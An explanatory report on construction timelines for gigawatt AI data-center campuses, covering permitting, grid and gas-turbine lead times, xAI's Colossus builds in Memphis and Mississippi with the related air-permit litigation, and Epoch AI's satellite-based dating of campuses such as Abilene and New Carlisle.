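# How long it takes to build a gigawatt AI data center: construction, permits and skilled labor

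## The steps from bare land to a working AI campus

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of neighboring data-center buildings under one owner or operator, with a total power capacity of at least one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies use these campuses to train AI models and run them for customers. The first campuses reached this size in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2, the Memphis campus of xAI (now part of SpaceX), first in its latest list, with 1,246 MW for its computing equipment alone. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is second with 1,037 MW, and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, is third with 824 MW.

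### What a campus contains

Data halls, long rooms filled with cabinets of computing equipment called racks, take up most of the floor space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a common Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries heat from the racks to a cooling plant beside the building or on its roof. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power. A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from high-voltage lines, and fiber-optic cables connect the site to outside networks. Some campuses also have their own gas turbines. The Abilene campus started on these and was to connect to the grid later.

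A campus's size can be measured by IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment alone, or by facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. Facility power is IT power multiplied by an overhead factor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a factor of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, unless there is better evidence for a given site. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, Abilene's 824 MW of IT power becomes 1.07 GW of facility power. At 1.2 it would be 989 MW, and Abilene would not yet count as a gigawatt campus. Epoch separately estimates 147 MW of facility power per building at Abilene, or about 1.18 GW for eight buildings, so the overhead factor there is probably nearer 1.4. Both measures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

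### The steps and their usual length

Developers choose land mainly for its power supply. George Mason University (2022), in an academic report on data centers, ranked power and fiber lines first among the criteria for a site. Cooling water and friendly regulation also mattered, while skilled construction workers were a secondary advantage. LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm, estimates that choosing a site takes two to six months. Bizety's *AI Factory* (2025), an industry blog post, allows three months for a feasibility study and then six to nine months for land purchase and permits, though the permits can take up to 18 months.

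Those are rules of thumb, and one analyst's estimates are much longer. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that developing a US data center takes 5.3 years for hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) and 8.4 years for everyone else. For hyperscalers, 3 years pass before construction begins, and building takes 2.3. For other developers, those figures are 5.7 and 2.7 years, so most of the hyperscalers' advantage comes before construction. Part of the gap between BloombergNEF's and Bizety's figures is probably due to what each counts. A developer can hold land for a long time while looking for a tenant, a loan or a power contract, and builders' schedules don't include that wait.

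Zoning and permits generally fall in this early phase, though how long they take varies a great deal by place. According to *Build AI in America* (2025), a report by the AI developer Anthropic, a US project generally needs every approval before construction can start, except the utility's approval to connect to the grid. A month's delay in zoning therefore delays the project by a month, whereas the grid connection can proceed during construction.

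The grid connection needs that head start. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) says data-center construction typically takes 18 to 36 months, while work on the power grid takes 5 to 10 years. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) gives 5 to 8 years where a large new load requires major reinforcement of the network, but only 1 to 1.5 years to first power where planners direct the project to a suitable site and the operator accepts limits on its power draw. The shorter times cover only a first phase of power and exclude local works such as the on-site substation.

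On-site generation is the other way to avoid the grid-connection queue, but estimates of how long it takes conflict. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes 40 to 42 months for a gas plant, from permitting to commissioning. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) considers a first off-grid phase possible in about 24 months. The shorter estimate is based on procurement times and assumes well-timed equipment orders, so it is best read as what a well-prepared developer might manage.

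Microsoft had permits for its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin by late July 2023 and planned to clear and grade the land until the fall, according to its *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*. Foundation work began in November, about four months after the permits. By late February 2024, steel frames were rising while crews still drove piles elsewhere on the site, and the local utility was about to start on a substation. Earthwork can take longer on difficult ground. At Alviso, where the work included soil cleanup, Microsoft's *Alviso datacenter construction update* lists site preparation as running from fall 2025 to summer 2026.

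Once the shell (structure, walls and roof) is complete, electricians, pipefitters and network crews fit out the building, installing the equipment inside and around it. Engineers then commission it, testing power and cooling under load before handing it over. Crews install racks as halls become ready, so the last stages overlap. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, covering interior fit-out, racks and network. Public figures for commissioning alone are poor. The 36-month schedule on gentic.news, an unsigned training page, includes four months for it. At Mount Pleasant, Microsoft (2026) started up equipment in April and declared the facility fully operational on June 23. A lack of specialists can add months to commissioning, according to Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction*.

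Estimates of total construction time vary less than estimates for individual stages. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that a single data-center building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Microsoft's *Hansen Farm datacenter construction update* gives neighbors in Manassas, Virginia, an estimate of 18 to 24 months. Building Design+Construction estimates about 18 months from groundbreaking to power for a 50 MW facility, and Anthropic expected up to two years for a state-of-the-art gigawatt site. Going from 50 MW to a gigawatt seems to add perhaps half a year, which makes sense if crews put up many buildings at the same time.

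Phases of a campus overlap too, so computers can run in one building while crews are still excavating the site of another. In March 2026, workers at Mount Pleasant were finishing interiors and landscaping in the first phase, laying foundations and erecting steel in the second, and moving earth for a third.

### Critical path and lead time

Many of these tasks happen in parallel, so the project takes less time than the sum of the durations above. The critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, sets the finish date. Speeding up a task brings that date forward only if the task is on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

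Lead time is the time between deciding on or ordering something and being able to use it. For large power transformers, it can be longer than the time needed to construct the building. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie that put the average wait from order to delivery at 128 weeks, and at 144 weeks for the largest units. The newsletter compares this with roughly two years, or 104 weeks, for the building. At the average wait, a developer who orders the transformer on the day of groundbreaking will have a finished building standing idle for about 24 weeks, and then still has to install and test the unit. If the developer orders it a year before groundbreaking, the transformer arrives about 28 weeks before the building is finished.

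*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* applies the same idea to gas plants. In its model, total time is the longer of the base time, which is 40 or 42 months, and the turbine's delivery time plus the construction left after it arrives. If delivery takes 36 months and 10 months of work remain, the plant takes 46 months, and faster permitting would not shorten that.

### Which months to count

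Mount Pleasant also shows that the build time for one building can reasonably be counted from different start dates. Data Center Dynamics reported that the plans became public in March 2023, for land earlier set aside for a factory of the electronics maker Foxconn. In its completion notice, Microsoft described the facility as "announced in May 2024" and cited two years of work, but steel had been going up since at least February 2024.

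| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Plans public, March 2023 | Fully operational, June 2026 | 39 |
| Permits and site preparation, July 2023 | Equipment startup, April 2026 | 33 |
| Foundation work, November 2023 | Equipment startup, April 2026 | 29 |
| Date in Microsoft's notice, May 2024 | Fully operational, June 2026 | 25 |

The build time is even shorter if counted from the finished shell. Epoch allows 150 days for the work after that point, so the last stage of a project like this one would take about five months, though a fast crew might finish in four. This stage is the right comparison for the best-known figure in the field, the 122 days that xAI reported for its first Colossus cluster, because xAI moved into an existing factory building. The gap between those 122 days and Mount Pleasant's 39 months comes mostly from different definitions of build time.

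The start of construction is also loosely defined. Microsoft's *Conover* update, on a site in North Carolina, dates it to March 2024, when a contractor was preparing the ground. Nearly two years later, another contractor was due to begin site preparation at Lyle Creek, with foundations to follow in mid-March 2026.

The build times that follow use the three milestones Epoch AI tracks. Construction starts at land clearing, the first visible earthwork. First operation is when the first building on the campus runs its computers. The last milestone is when facility power reaches 1 GW, even if more buildings are still to come. Time spent before land clearing is preparation and needs its own figure. Land clearing is a useful starting point because outsiders can see it, whereas a company's decision to build usually leaves no public trace. First operation is less precise, because some companies date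 it from the first power draw and others from the first working cluster of chips. Where neither date is public, Epoch falls back on the 150 days and moves the estimate later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

### Why build time matters for AI

Developers have so far trained their largest models mainly inside single data centers, where short physical links let the chips work as one machine, so the size of the largest training run depends partly on the size of the largest site. In July 2025, Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has grown at a similar pace, doubling about every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continues, the record will grow about fivefold during a two-year build, so a developer who clears land today for a campus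 as large as the current record holder would open it at about a fifth of the size of the largest site at that time. Each year of delay would more than halve that fraction. Training spread across several sites would make the size of a run depend less on the size of any one site. In November 2025, Epoch AI thought single-site training would probably remain the norm for two more years, but called that far from clear.

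### The evidence and its weak points

Company accounts of record-speed builds give the most detail about methods, but the companies choose which period to report as the build time. Satellite images are independent of the companies and show cleared land, roofs and cooling units well, but they show hardly any wiring or chips. Even a site's power capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reckons that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Commercial tracking adds a selection problem. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, gives build times in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) only for projects that break ground.

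Announced plans are a poor guide to what gets built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will drop or scale back 51 percent of the giant projects they proposed between 2021 and 2024. Permit files are a more reliable guide to developers' intentions, but plans change after filing, and many local governments put nothing online. Counts of blocked projects rely on press coverage and can group six-month delays with cancellations. Labor statistics cover whole trades, so the share of electricians who work on data centers has to be estimated. Much of the literature on cooling and faster building methods comes from firms that sell them. Differences in law and in what counts as a start date complicate comparisons with other countries. The older industrial projects that people still cite tend to be the ones that went unusually fast.

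## A record build examined: xAI's Colossus in Memphis

xAI has built two campuses named Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 occupies a former appliance factory and has 340 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, near the Mississippi state line, is the gigawatt campus. Both began in existing buildings and ran on gas turbines before permanent power was ready, so they test how fast a developer can fill a finished shell with working chips if it doesn't wait for the grid or, its opponents argue, for permits.

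### Colossus 1 by date

The factory dates from 2010. A $97 million state grant helped pay for it, and it closed in 2020, according to WREG, a local television station. The building had 785,000 square feet of space and floors strong enough for server racks, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything* (2026), from the newsletter Infrastructure Research. But Data Center Dynamics reported that the site had only 8 MW of power available, about 6 percent of what xAI's first 100,000 chips would draw.

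Accounts differ on when xAI chose the site. *xAI Colossus Memphis* (2026), an anonymous annotated collection of permits and court papers, gives March 2024. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) gives June, but that is probably the date of the public announcement, June 5. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* show a new road on the site by April 24, which fits a decision in March. Infrastructure Research starts from December 2023, when a holding company bought the factory, and counts six months of building before the announcement, but the satellite images don't support that much work.

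By June 12, sixteen gas turbines with a combined capacity of 106 MW stood outside the building. The city utility had raised the grid supply from 8 to 50 MW by August 1. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk first turned on the cluster in July, after only 19 days, probably counted from the first racks to the first training. Epoch estimates that 25,000 chips were running on August 11, with 35 MW of IT power. With cooling included, that is about as much as a 50 MW connection can supply.

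On September 2, Musk wrote that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online over the weekend: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." That puts the start around May 3, nine days after the road appeared.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First racks (probably) | First training, July 2024 | 19 days | All building, power and cooling work |
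| Public announcement, June 5, 2024 | 100,000 chips, September 2, 2024 | 89 days | Six weeks of site work |
| Musk's implied start, about May 3, 2024 | 100,000 chips, September 2, 2024 | 122 days | Site search, purchase, first visible work |
| New road, April 24, 2024 | 100,000 chips, September 2, 2024 | 131 days | Site search and purchase |
| Sale of the factory, December 2023 | 100,000 chips, September 2, 2024 | 8 to 9 months | Permanent power |
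| New road, April 24, 2024 | Grid power for the whole first phase, May 1, 2025 | 372 days | Permanent cooling |

Satellite images therefore support the 122-day figure to within nine days, but its end date is less certain because the site may not have had enough power for all the chips. The 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power, which would need 167 to 195 MW in total at Epoch's usual overhead factors of 1.2 to 1.4. The grid supplied 50 MW and the turbines visible in June could add 106 MW, for a total of 156 MW. xAI was still bringing in turbines, and had 27 by late November, so it may have closed the shortfall by September. If it hadn't, "online" meant that the chips were connected but could not all run at full load.

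The timing of the expansion to 200,000 chips is also in doubt. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* repeats the usual figure of 92 more days, which would put the doubling in early December 2024. But in January, Fortune (2025) described even the first facility as not fully online, and Epoch doesn't count 200,000 chips at the site until February 17, 2025, 168 days after Musk's post. Perhaps xAI had installed the chips by December but needed until February to get them running.

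### What made the speed possible

Because the shell was already standing, 131 days is fast but not extraordinary next to the 150 days Epoch allows after the roof is finished. xAI's harder task was bringing in all the power and cooling equipment during those months, since the factory had none of what a data center needs and its supply was 8 MW.

xAI rented much of its power and cooling equipment, including generators and about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. It also got chips sooner by taking some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. The dates show that the trades' work overlapped heavily. Turbines arrived while the utility was upgrading the grid supply, and chips were running in one part of the building while other parts were still empty. xAI reportedly kept crews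 working around the clock, but without figures for hours or crew size, there is no way to tell how many days that saved.

Turbines probably saved the most time. The first phase did not have full grid power until May 1, 2025, when a new substation was delivering 150 MW, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Without turbines, xAI could have run about a quarter of its first 100,000 chips in August 2024 and would have waited around eight months, until the following spring, for most of the rest. The Chamber also listed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, meant to power the site during outages and relieve the grid at peak hours. The batteries made the supply steadier, but they only store power, so they could not have replaced the turbines.

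Many accounts of Colossus repeat a poorly supported claim that the substation took 97 days to build. *The Factory That Changed Everything* credits xAI with the work, while gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* calls it the utility's substation. Neither gives a source for the figure, and there is no known statement from the utility or xAI behind it. The newsletter Infrastructure Research also dates the substation's completion to August 2024, which conflicts with everything else on record. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved the 150 MW only in November 2024. The utility was still scheduling construction in January 2025, according to Fortune, and The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* uses xAI's power bills to date the full connection to April. The utility finished its 50 MW upgrade in August 2024, so the newsletter may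 have confused the two jobs. Crews could still have built the substation in 97 days over the winter.

Infrastructure Research also gives 97 days for the next 150 MW substation, but construction speed hardly mattered there. Satellite images showed the substation nearly finished in the fall of 2025, but TVA's board did not approve the additional power until February 12, 2026, according to the newsletter.

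xAI saved time at the start partly by leaving some work for later. In September 2025, while xAI was replacing rented chillers with permanent cooling towers, Epoch cut its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November. The last chillers were out of use by February 11, 2026, when the final substation also appeared connected. That was nearly 22 months after the road, about as long as an ordinary data center takes from groundbreaking to completion, but xAI had been using the building for 17 of those months. A water-recycling plant meant to spare the local aquifer was delayed further, because Musk put it on hold until Colossus 2 was complete.

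### Colossus 2 by month

Colossus 2 began with a warehouse of about a million square feet. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the project to March 7, 2025, when xAI acquired the building and 100 adjacent acres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the first land clearing a week earlier, on February 28. The months below are counted from February 28, and the November figure comes from Epoch's latest ranking.

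| Date | Estimated IT power | Months since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 7.7 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 13.2 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 15.5 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 20 to 21 |

Reaching first operation therefore took less than eight months. Facility power passed 1 GW between April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 15.5 months after land clearing. The June power estimate is a little high, because Epoch's calculations from cooling equipment support only about 850 MW of IT power, which is still just over 1 GW of facility power at the lowest overhead factor.

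Musk had claimed a gigawatt much earlier. In late 2025, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, he called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it was operational. In mid-January, Epoch still estimated it at 239 MW.

The images also suggest that power, rather than the building, probably held up the first cluster for up to two months. On August 22, 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and some racks had been in place since July. They conclude that xAI did in six months what took 15 months at Abilene, though those six months run only from a finished warehouse to the installation of cooling equipment. Several turbines were still not fully connected on September 8. They looked connected on October 19, the date Epoch uses for first operation.

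That power came from Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line, where xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant site, filled it with turbines and ran power lines to the data center. In January 2025 the head of the city utility, MLGW, had called the supply xAI wanted in Memphis "a physics problem, not a political problem." MLGW noted that the new warehouse was close to a large substation and a TVA gas plant. But in May 2026 Colossus 2 still had no utility power, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

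### The turbine dispute in Memphis

The US Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a large stationary source of pollution. "Nonroad engines," a category meant for mobile machinery, fall under separate rules and need no such permit. The dispute is over whether a gas turbine on a trailer counts as a nonroad engine.

xAI had turbines at Colossus 1 for more than a year before it had a permit for any of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, first demanded enforcement in August 2024. At its peak, the site had 35 turbines with over 420 MW of capacity, which could emit an estimated 1,000 to 2,100 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The estimate assumes heavy use, and nobody measured the emissions at the exhaust.

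On July 2, 2025, the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines, limiting them to about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In a companion letter, it declared that temporary turbines of any size were nonroad engines and had never needed a permit. The civil rights organization NAACP and a Memphis nonprofit appealed. They pointed out that an engine cannot legally count as nonroad if it is covered by the federal emission standards for stationary sources. Those standards apply to turbines above a certain fuel use, which even the smallest turbine at Colossus exceeded sixfold, and they expressly cover turbines mounted on vehicles for portability. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one without deciding this question, accepting xAI's word that the unpermitted turbines were gone.

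A month later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, treats turbines in long-term, fixed use as stationary even if they are portable. The rule undercut the county's theory but came too late to matter for Colossus 1. By the spring of 2026, the EPA had opened no enforcement case against xAI.

### The turbine dispute in Mississippi

By then xAI had done the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines there would be exempt from permitting because they were mobile (mounted on trailers) and temporary (each on site for less than 12 months). xAI installed 27 between August and December. On March 10, 2026, the state permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, about 1.2 GW in total, after a hearing at which no one spoke in favor of them.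 That permit did not cover the trailer-mounted turbines already running.

The NAACP, represented by the legal nonprofits Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued in federal court on April 14. It alleged that xAI had built and run a major pollution source without permits or the required controls, and without meeting limits for hazardous pollutants. On May 6, the NAACP sought a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case proceeds, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

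The residents' case rests on the plant's size and its proximity to homes. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* places the original 27 turbines half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, with the potential to emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives figures of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde for the larger plant of October 2026. Residents also brought a proposed class action over noise and falling home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

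xAI set out its side in an October appeal brief, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarizes. It had written approval from the state. The area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and xAI's modeling shows no violations caused by the turbines. A binding state order sets a retirement date for each one, and nearly a dozen have already gone. Mississippi's own argument is about authority: it regards the lawsuit as a threat to its power to regulate, according to Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. The governor has cited a $20 billion investment and thousands of jobs.

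The two sides' claims about air quality contradict each other less than they seem to, because an official designation can lag behind monitor readings. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center petitioned the EPA to change the area's status because four of its five ozone monitors had recorded levels above the standard. Neither the designation nor the readings show how much of the ozone comes from xAI's turbines.

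In June the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on xAI's side, citing national security. DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department had described military use of Grok, xAI's AI model, in the war with Iran. When the trial judge, Debra Brown, did not promptly rule on the request, the Justice Department asked the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to pause the proceedings. The Fifth Circuit refused because there was no ruling yet to review.

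On October 19 Brown allowed the United States to join the case but ruled that it could not end a citizens' lawsuit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its contrary view, but that this view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The decision removes xAI's main defense but does not establish liability. As of early November, no ruling on the injunction had been reported.

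### Whether the dispute slowed the build

No court or regulator is known to have halted work at either campus. By Cleanview's count, the number of turbines in Southaven grew from 27 in December 2025 to 59 in mid-May 2026, when the lawsuit was already under way. IT power at Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled between October and June.

Opposition may have affected where xAI built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues link the move to Mississippi to resistance in Memphis, and Epoch considers faster approval a possible motive. If so, the move caused little delay, while waiting for permitted power would have caused far more. The permanent power plant is due in early 2027, according to court documents cited by Our Tupelo, at least 14 months after the first cluster was running in October 2025. However, xAI might have applied for the permanent plant sooner without a temporary one.

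The possible penalties look small beside the revenue from the campuses. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a single continuing violation, the penalties for a full year would total $1.23 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two campuses, according to the SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). More turbines or more counts per turbine would increase the penalties, but a company making this comparison in 2025 would have had little financial reason to wait. An injunction is the more serious threat, because a campus without utility power would have no other source of electricity.

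### Limits on training at Colossus 1

Anthropic now uses all of Colossus 1. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models across three sites but ran into delays on links of more than ten miles, which an aging network worsened. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites the mix of chips as another cause. The site has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s, and in a training run that keeps all chips in step, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones finish.

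These reports plausibly show that Colossus 1 fitted poorly into a larger cluster in 2026, but not that it never worked for training. xAI reported running jobs with more than 150,000 chips there in February 2025. The 122-day rush did not cause the mixture of chip types, since the first 100,000 chips were all H100s and xAI added the other types over the following year. The rental income alone is a sufficient motive for the lease. The Information has also reported low use of xAI's chips across the company, which suggests that some of the trouble lay in running large clusters rather than in this building.

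### How far others could copy it

Colossus shows that a company can connect 100,000 chips in an empty factory in about four months, and can reach a gigawatt in 13 to 15.5 months starting with a warehouse. Two builds by one company are too few to tell how often others would match those times. Because xAI used most of its shortcuts together, it's also unclear how much each one contributed.

Some of the shortcuts also get scarcer as more developers use them. If xAI really leased a quarter of the country's mobile cooling for Colossus 1, four such projects at once would have used all of it, each still far short of a gigawatt. In 2025, xAI accounted for 67 percent of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental company. The EPA's rule and Brown's decision have also narrowed the legal opening for placing unpermitted turbines beside a data center.

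The best evidence of how quickly xAI can build a shell will come from Colossus 2's third building, since neither campus shows this yet. The building's roof was half finished in June 2026, and Epoch expected the building to be complete in February 2027.

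## What satellite tracking shows about the first gigawatt campuses

xAI began both Colossus campuses with a building that was already standing. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the developers of Stargate (the data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank) began with bare land, so their schedules are a better guide to how long a gigawatt campus takes. The companies publish only scattered dates. Most of what outsiders know about the pace of building comes from Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images.

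### How Epoch dates and measures a campus

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and older databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images. Its researchers had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in these images.

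Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting. They show when land was cleared and roofs went up, but they are too coarse to show equipment. Counting cooling units requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, and Epoch has only five of those for Abilene and three for each of Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses.

Epoch estimates power from cooling, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying by the number of units gives the cooling capacity of the whole site. Some of that capacity removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides by an overhead factor to get IT power, then multiplies by its usual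 1.2 or 1.4 to get facility power.

For one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity closely matches the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, a flow of three gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

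Epoch checks its estimates against permits and company statements. Air permits list the number and size of the backup generators. Developers often install enough generators to cover a building's peak load, but increasingly install less at the largest AI sites. When a company discloses its chip count, Epoch can calculate IT power from that instead, which it considers more reliable. For Abilene, six sources put facility power between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

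Epoch's cooling model was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere, it gave 77 to 118 percent of whatever other estimate was available. Epoch had tuned the model on these same reference sites, however, so the errors at new sites could be larger. In theory, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it.

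Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The current estimate for the building is 369 MW of IT power. The model can't be used at New Carlisle because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans. The estimates there come from filings, press reports and the efficiency of Amazon's chips.

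Satellite images can date construction more reliably than they can estimate power, and they can show when a builder has announced progress too early. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in the United Arab Emirates reported that steel structures were complete, but images from that month still showed unfinished foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

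The start of operation is harder to date because it happens indoors. Without direct evidence, Epoch AI assumes by default that it comes 150 days after the roof is finished.

### Months to first operation and to 1 GW

The table gives Epoch's dates for six campuses. The months are counted from land clearing.

| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | Months | About 1 GW of facility power | Months |
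|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | Feb. 28, 2025 | Oct. 19, 2025 | 7.7 | April to June 2026 | 13 to 15.5 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | May 31, 2024 | Sept. 26, 2025 | 15.9 | Nov. 1, 2026 | 29 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | Feb. 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 16.5 | March 23, 2026 | 25.5 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 9, 2023 | Oct. 14, 2025 | 30 | Not reached | – |
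| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 14, 2023 | April 16, 2026 | 33 | Feb. 2027 to May 2028 (projected) | 43 to 58 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | April 14, 2022 | Oct. 14, 2025 | 42 | Jan. to July 2027 (projected) | 57 to 63 |

The earlier 1 GW dates for Fairwater Wisconsin and Prometheus assume an overhead factor of 1.4, and the later dates assume 1.2. Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power, so even at the higher factor its facility power is 890 MW, below 1 GW.

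The campuses that broke ground in 2022 and 2023 took 30 to 42 months to first operation, while those that started later took 8 to 16.5 months. The later group is bound to look fast, because a campus that broke ground in 2024 can have a first-operation date by now only if it was built fairly quickly. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, is not in the table because it had no building in operation 23 months after crews began clearing its land in December 2024. Builders may well have become faster too as demand for AI grew.

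### New Carlisle

Amazon's campus consists of many similar buildings, most with about 57 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first clearing, in the northern section, to February 9, 2024, and clearing in the southern section to June. The first seven buildings had roofs by about January 2025. Epoch counts them as running from June 23, 2025, with 398 MW, based only on their roofs having been complete for more than five months.

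In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is roughly what seven buildings hold. Installing that many chips takes time, so the first building must have been running well before October, which makes the June date plausible.

Buildings 8 to 11 were running by December 23, raising IT power to 626 MW. Some generators at Buildings 12 to 16 were still incomplete on February 9, 2026, but Epoch estimates that these buildings were running by March 23, bringing the campus to 910 MW of IT power and about 1.09 GW of facility power. By then Amazon had added 512 MW in nine months, or about one 57 MW building a month.

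Buildings 17 and 18 had complete roofs in June 2026, but crews were still installing the equipment around them. Epoch counts both buildings from October 19, which brings the campus to 1,037 MW.

Epoch expects the next 14 buildings to be running in March 2028. Earlier buildings took 22 months, and Epoch counts the same time from May 2026, when it says several foundations were visible. But its notes on a June 3 image describe the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the later observation is right, Epoch started the 22-month count too early.

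### Abilene

Stargate's first campus has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Crusoe, the company building it, started with the two northern buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the land clearing there to May 31, 2024. The first shell was complete in December 2024, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. By late June 2025, Building 1's chillers were in place and Oracle was delivering the first racks.

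Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was live. An image from September 26 showed cars parked in neat rows at Building 1 but construction trucks still at Building 2. Epoch therefore counts Building 1 as live from September and Building 2 from December 24, the completion date in a state filing.

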